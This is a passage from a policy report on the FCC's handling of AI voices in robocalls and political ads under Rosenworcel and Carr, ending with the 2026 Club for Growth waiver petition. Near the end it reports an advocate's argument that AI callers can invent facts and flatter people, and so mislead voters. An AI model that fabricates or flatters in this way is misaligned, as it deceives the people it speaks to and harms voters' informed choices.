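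Members of Congress divided much as the commissioners had. Cantwell's committee voted 14–12 along party lines to reject a Republican attempt to bar the rules. Twelve House Democrats wrote to Rosenworcel in support, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *E&C Democrats Praise FCC Work to Shine Light on AI-Generated Content* (2024). Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, sponsored a bill to block the proposal and anything "substantially similar".

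### A notice for AI calls

On 7 August 2024 the commission adopted a separate proposal on calls and texts, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The February ruling had already required consent for calls with AI voices, but callers did not have to mention AI. The FCC proposed that they disclose it both when they ask for consent and at the start of each call that uses an AI-generated voice. A clinic that uses an AI voice for appointment reminders would have to tell patients that agreeing to automated calls may include AI calls, then disclose the AI again at the start of each call.

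The FCC proposed to define an AI-generated call as a call or text message that used computational technology or machine learning to process language and produce its voice or words. The definition covered only outgoing calls, so a company could still let an AI system answer its customer service line without a notice. Texts counted only if the sender used automatic dialling equipment as the TCPA defines it, and the sender would have to disclose the use of AI when obtaining consent but not in each message.

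Many companies already had customers' consent to automated calls. The FCC asked whether it should let them keep relying on that consent, since asking millions of people again would be expensive. It also asked whether customers should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other robocalls.

In February, the FCC had left open how the TCPA's restrictions on artificial and prerecorded voices apply to people with disabilities who speak through software. It now proposed to exempt calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities, whether or not their software used AI, as long as the calls contained no advertising. Callers would not have to prove a disability, because the FCC thought that would invade their privacy and saw no evidence yet of abuse, though it asked whether scammers might exploit the exemption. The exemption would not settle how the law treats other people who alter their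 voices with software.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, supported notices during calls but wanted consent rules to depend on a call's risk. It noted that many AI voices only deliver simple information, such as the time of a medical appointment. EPIC asked the FCC to require explicit consent when an AI system interacts with the person called or clones a particular person's voice. This would have focused the consent rules on the calls most likely to deceive, while the ad proposal did not try to single out ads in this way.

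### Scam detection and Simington's objection

The FCC attached an inquiry about software that listens to calls as they happen and warns people of scams. Google was testing a version that runs on the phone, without an internet connection, and looks for language typical of fraud. Microsoft offered phone companies a service that analyses calls in the network. Another developer, OriginStory, was working on a way to mark speech as human as it is recorded, so that the listener's device could check the mark.

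The FCC acknowledged that tools which analyse what people say pose "significant privacy risks". It asked whether using them should require consent from the person receiving the call, the caller or both, and noted that requiring the caller's consent could let scammers block their use. It also asked whether to ban such tools from recording calls, keeping transcripts or using the analysis for anything else.

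Simington approved the rest of the item but only concurred in the questions about monitoring, meaning he neither voted against them nor endorsed them. He wrote that even suggesting "ubiquitous third-party monitoring" of calls in the name of safety was "beyond the pale". The FCC had asked about systems that analyse everyone's calls in the network and systems that keep the analysis on a customer's own phone, and his objection is stronger against the first kind.

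The commissioners mostly agreed on the proposal for calls, less than a month after they had split over ads. The law probably explains the difference. The TCPA already regulated calls with artificial voices, so a notice about AI was a small addition to callers' existing duties. Carr wrote that the proposal mostly implemented "this particular statute" and that his colleagues had made changes to meet his concerns. The ad proposal rested on a general power and would have put government notices on political speech shortly before an election. Robocalls are also an easier target because unwanted and illegal calls and texts are the FCC's largest source of consumer complaints. The breadth of the definitions does not explain the difference, since the one for calls was also very broad.

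### Two unfinished proposals

The FEC did not write the rules for online ads that Rosenworcel had hoped for. Axios (2024) reported that in August 2024 Cooksey proposed closing Public Citizen's petition without new rules and expected to win the vote. In September the FEC declined to write a rule and instead issued an interpretation that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies to any technology, including AI. This may help against some deceptive deepfakes in federal campaigns, but it does not require anyone to disclose AI use.

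The FCC moved the deadline for replies on the ad proposal from 19 September to 11 October. Replies on the calls proposal were due on 25 October (Federal Register, 2024), less than two weeks before the election. Rosenworcel's spokesperson told Neenan on 7 October that the agency planned to "move forward" with the ad rules. Rosenworcel left office the following January without a final order on either proposal, and Carr, who had dissented from the ad proposal, took over.

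As of December 2026, no known FCC order has adopted or specifically withdrawn either proposal, so neither is binding. Under Carr, the FCC has closed 2,048 inactive proceedings, according to TV Tech's *FCC Closes More Than 2,000 Inactive Proceedings*, but it is unclear whether these two were among them.

The commission has kept working on robocalls through other proceedings. In October 2025 it adopted a set of robocall proposals under different docket numbers (FCC, 2025). In September 2026 it published a draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (FCC, 2026), which would let callers treat a request to stop one kind of informational call as applying only to that kind. The draft's listed changes do not include a notice about AI.

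A House bill, H.R. 1027, would require callers to disclose when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human, and it was still pending in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026).

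## How was her AI record judged when she left, and what has lasted?

On 21 November 2024, Rosenworcel announced that she would leave the FCC on 20 January 2025. Few people assessed her work on AI in the following two months. Accounts of her tenure from that period cover communications policy as a whole, and AI is a small part of them.

Yvette Clarke (2024), a New York Democrat in the House of Representatives, did mention AI. In a statement on the day of the announcement, she first praised her work with Rosenworcel on the Affordable Connectivity Program, which helped households pay for internet access. She then thanked Rosenworcel for her partnership on the challenges of the digital age, "including the rapid rise of Artificial Intelligence". Clarke did not name an AI ruling, penalty or proposal, so she was crediting Rosenworcel for attention to the subject more than for any particular result.

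Rosenworcel gave AI more room, though still not much, in her own year-end note, *2024 in Review* (Rosenworcel, 2025). The note began with broadband and the 23 million households that had enrolled in the connectivity programme before its money ran out. Its passage on the future opened with several paragraphs on space policy. AI got one paragraph of five sentences, plus three sentences in a passage on robocalls. Net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, got a single sentence.

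She wrote that "you can't talk about the future without talking about artificial intelligence", but she put her paragraph on AI under national security and public safety, after cyberattacks and insecure equipment. It covered the New Hampshire calls, the ruling, the fine and the proposal on political ads. She did not mention radios that find their own frequencies or networks that repair themselves, her first two reasons for optimism in 2023.

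The note also overstated the ruling's effect. Rosenworcel wrote that the FCC's finding on AI voice cloning "led us to fine the individual behind the calls $6 million", but the FCC imposed the fine under the law against false caller ID and could have done so without the ruling.

At Rosenworcel's last monthly meeting, on 15 January 2025, each bureau chief presented the achievements of the past four years. Broadband Breakfast's *'Top Hits' From Jessica Rosenworcel's Farewell FCC Meeting* (2025) quoted her saying "on every count we did the work", in reference to the whole agency under Biden rather than AI in particular.

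Her Republican colleagues, Carr and Simington, had criticised parts of the AI agenda by then, but neither had condemned all of it. Carr had fought the proposal on political ads, and Simington had objected to the monitoring of calls and dissented from Kramer's fine. Both had voted for the robocall ruling. No one in industry, advocacy groups or the press is known to have assessed her AI work as a whole in those weeks. It was early to do so, since the ruling was less than a year old and both disclosure proposals were unfinished.

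### The ruling in court

The ruling was the FCC's interpretation of a statute, and such interpretations now carry less weight in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency's reasoning may still persuade them.

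Rosenworcel responded that the FCC could manage because its decisions are so technical, but that argument gives the AI ruling little support. "Artificial" is an everyday word, and a judge can decide whether it covers a synthetic voice without help from engineers. Its everyday meaning also favours the FCC, though, so the ruling may survive without deference.

In June 2025 the Court went further in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*. A chiropractic practice had sued the healthcare company McKesson under the TCPA in 2014 over unsolicited fax advertisements. During the case, the FCC ruled that the act's provisions on fax machines did not cover online fax services, and the trial court followed the FCC. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the trial court was not bound by that ruling. Until then, many courts had treated an FCC order as binding unless someone had challenged it directly in an appeals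 court soon after its release. A district judge can now interpret the TCPA independently in an ordinary lawsuit, while giving the FCC's view appropriate respect.

*AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025), an article on the legal blog TCPAWorld, argued that companies that use AI voices still need consent under the TCPA despite the decision. That is sound advice, because the consent requirement comes from the statute, not the FCC.

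A caller who plays a recording of a cloned voice would gain nothing by contesting the ruling, since the act restricts recordings anyway. A company whose software composes its replies during the call would have to make the difficult argument that a machine-made voice is not "artificial". An employee who speaks live through software that changes her accent would have a better case.

State attorneys general have lost some of the certainty the ruling gave them. They can still cite it, but judges do not have to follow it. It is unclear whether any court has applied or questioned it. The court in the voters' suit against Kramer did not rely on it.

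According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court struck down a different consent rule from Rosenworcel's FCC on 24 January 2025, citing agency overreach. She had left four days earlier, and the rule was due to take effect three days later. It would have required telemarketers to get a consumer's consent separately for each seller, so that one online form could not cover a long list of companies. Carr's FCC formally repealed it that July. The AI ruling is less vulnerable to the same objection because the FCC applied the act's existing consent requirement to a new kind of voice without making it stricter.

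Congress could remove the remaining doubt by passing the Creating Legal and Ethical AI Recordings Act, a House bill that would give statutory authority for standards on systems that transmit AI-generated phone messages. It was one of several robocall bills pending in May 2026.

The outlook for the fine is worse. Kramer has refused to pay, and the Congressional Research Service reports that people who make illegal robocalls rarely pay their fines. Between January 2018 and November 2023 the FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department for collection, which actively pursued two. The department's efforts can succeed, as they did in 2024, when it recovered $9.9 million from an Idaho resident over thousands of spoofed calls.

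### What Carr kept and what he loosened

Carr has left the AI-voice ruling in place, and the Congressional Research Service described it as current law in a May 2026 report. That report could mislead readers by suggesting that a scam call in a cloned voice is not legally a robocall unless the caller also uses automatic dialling equipment. In its draft order of September 2026, the FCC defines a robocall more broadly, as any call made either with such equipment or with an artificial or prerecorded voice. Under that definition, a scammer who dials someone by hand and plays a relative's cloned voice is making a robocall.

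Carr has also kept robocalls near the top of the agenda, calling illegal robocalls the FCC's "top consumer protection priority" in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026). His proposals focus more on who puts a call onto the network than on how the caller made the voice.

The FCC set out the first large group of them in October 2025. Its *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* (2025) would require a phone company that tells its customer a number is probably genuine to send the caller's verified name too. Phone companies would also have to indicate when a call comes from abroad. A verified name might help someone who receives a call from a cloned voice, because they could check the caller's identity without relying on how the voice sounds. But it would not reveal that the voice was synthetic, as Rosenworcel's proposed notice was meant to do.

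In that document, the FCC asked whether AI could help phone companies analyse foreign calls or verify who was calling, much as Rosenworcel had hoped AI would catch illegal calls. The FCC also raised AI as a possible reason to deregulate. Telemarketers may not abandon more than 3% of their calls, a rule meant to spare people from answering the phone to silence. The FCC asked whether it still needed the rule now that dialling systems appear to use AI to run more efficiently.

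In 2026 the commission turned to the companies that supply and carry the calls. In March it proposed making it harder for illegal callers to get phone numbers. Carr (2026) said in his *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* on that proposal that the FCC was "tackling the problem at every point of the call path". In April the FCC asked what a phone company should have to find out about its customers before letting them place calls. In May it proposed that companies also investigate the carriers that hand them calls, and refuse traffic from those likely to be a source of illegal calls.

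The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), adopted in July, deals with a public register in which phone companies describe what they do to stop illegal calls. The register holds more than 11,000 filings, and a company may accept calls directly only from providers listed in it. The FCC proposed requiring more information from providers and making it harder for those it has removed to return.

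These plans would impose duties on the whole industry much like those Rosenworcel's settlement imposed on one carrier, Lingo. If the commission adopts them, they may do more to stop the next fake call than a notice that a call uses AI, since a scammer would have little reason to give one. They would do less about a caller who is easy to identify and uses a misleading voice anyway.

Both chairs also used the register for enforcement. In December 2024, under Rosenworcel, the FCC ordered 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay on the register. In August 2025, under Carr, it removed 185 providers and later more than 1,200 others, according to the Congressional Research Service. The states stayed active too. In August 2025, a bipartisan group of 51 attorneys general sent warning letters to 37 phone companies that they said had broken FCC robocall rules.

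Carr's FCC has been more willing to relax the rules on withdrawing consent. In February 2024 the commission decided that consumers could withdraw consent from a company by any reasonable means, and that one request would stop all its robocalls and automated texts. The FCC has since postponed the one-request rule until 31 January 2027, and the September 2026 draft would drop it for informational calls. If a patient then told a clinic to stop its AI-voice payment reminders, the clinic could keep using the same voice for appointment reminders. The draft would also let companies choose a single method for withdrawing consent.

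The National Consumer Law Center, which represents consumers' interests, joined the American Bankers Association in asking the FCC to revisit the rule, so changing it was not simply a retreat from consumer protection. They feared that someone who opted out of one kind of message might lose fraud alerts as well. No commenter opposed changing the rule. Some wanted companies to offer a way to stop all messages, but the draft would only ask for comments on that idea.

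### A federal standard for AI models

The presidential order asked Carr to open a proceeding on a federal AI standard, a further departure from Rosenworcel's approach. No known rule has resulted so far.

Both chairs' plans involve disclosure, but for different purposes. Rosenworcel wanted people to know when they were hearing or seeing AI, and she relied on state attorneys general to help enforce the law on calls. She favoured a federal standard that respected state work towards the same goal. The order concerns disclosure about the models themselves and is meant to replace a patchwork of state requirements with one national rule. That could benefit companies that operate in all 50 states, but states would lose the power to require stricter disclosure.

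An FCC standard for AI models faces a legal difficulty that Carr himself raised in 2024, when he argued that Congress had never given the agency power to require AI notices in political ads. Rosenworcel could at least reply that the FCC regulates the stations that air those ads. It does not regulate AI developers, so such a standard would need a broader reading of its powers than the one Carr rejected. After *Loper Bright*, a court would not defer to the agency's reading.

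### The Club for Growth request

The most direct challenge to the protection that the 2024 ruling confirmed came from the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and other economic policies. On 31 August 2026 it asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices in calls to mobile phones without prior express consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) confirms that the request includes AI-generated voices. The request covers noncommercial political calls by anyone, not only the Club for Growth.

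The group asked for an exemption because AI voices fall under the TCPA, which it did not dispute. If the FCC agreed, the 2024 ruling would remain in force but would no longer lead to a consent requirement for these calls.

The group proposed applying the conditions that already cover noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines, which the FCC exempted from its consent requirement in 1992. According to the Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks public controversies, a caller could make no more than three calls to the same number in 30 days, would have to offer an automated way to opt out, and would have to keep its own do-not-call list. The person called could not be charged for the call.

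According to the petition, the current rules "chill important political speech". The group wanted to use AI to reach potential voters before the November midterms, including in more languages. It argued that the change would also make polls more accurate by reaching more people, the Associated Press reported. The FCC already lets companies make some automated calls to mobile phones without consent, such as calls about package deliveries and bank accounts, and the group asked for the same treatment for political speech. It also denied that its calls were robocalls.

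That denial conflicts with the FCC's definition, under which any call in an artificial or prerecorded voice is a robocall. The comparison with banks is more serious, since it is odd that a parcel notice can reach a mobile phone without consent when a message about an election cannot. But the bank exemption is narrow. According to the FCC's September draft, it covers only four purposes, all related to fraud, data breaches or money transfers, and banks may call only numbers their customers have provided. The draft would loosen the limit on which numbers banks may call, but the calls would still go to their own customers. The Club for Growth wants to call people who may never have dealt with it. Under the consent rule, campaigns can also still have volunteers dial by hand and speak for themselves.

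Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, urged the agency not to approve the request, as *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* (Shepardson, 2026) reported on 7 October. She told the Associated Press that it would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", and said that groups with undisclosed donors were already using AI to put inflammatory words in candidates' mouths. In a statement the next day, she warned of "chaos and deception so close to Election Day". The advocacy group Common Cause also objected.

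In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) argued for the National Consumer Law Center that the proposed limits would protect nobody. The cap of three calls in 30 days applies to each caller, so if 20 campaigns, political action committees and nonprofits used their full allowance, one voter could receive 60 calls in that period. The average American received about 13 robocalls of all kinds in April 2026. Callers would also have 10 days to honour a request to stop, which could be much of the final stretch of a campaign. Rouzer added that AI systems can invent facts and flatter people, so they could mislead voters even if the campaign did not intend it.

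EPIC told the FCC that unwanted political calls to mobile phones are at least as harmful as other unwanted calls. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the change could weaken a major deterrent. Other laws against voter intimidation and deception would still apply, as would the law on false caller ID that the FCC used to fine Kramer.

Harper's point is strong because those laws are harder to use. A prosecutor or regulator generally has to prove deception or bad intent, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression even though he admitted arranging the calls. Under the TCPA, a voter or state attorney general need only show that the call used an artificial or prerecorded voice and that the recipient had not agreed to it. The exemption would remove that simpler claim for any political call that met the conditions.

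It might also be harder to overturn in court than the 2024 ruling. Congress expressly allowed the FCC to exempt some calls to mobile phones from the consent requirement if the recipient does not pay for them. Judges can now reject the FCC's view of what "artificial" means, but they would have less room to reject an exemption that the act permits.

The FCC took comments until 5 October and replies until 19 October, 15 days before the midterms on 3 November. The Associated Press reported that the FCC could rule as soon as late October. The Dispute Index listed the request as still pending on 20 October, and no decision is known since then. The election that made the request urgent has passed, but the exemption described in the FCC's notice has no end date and could apply to later campaigns.
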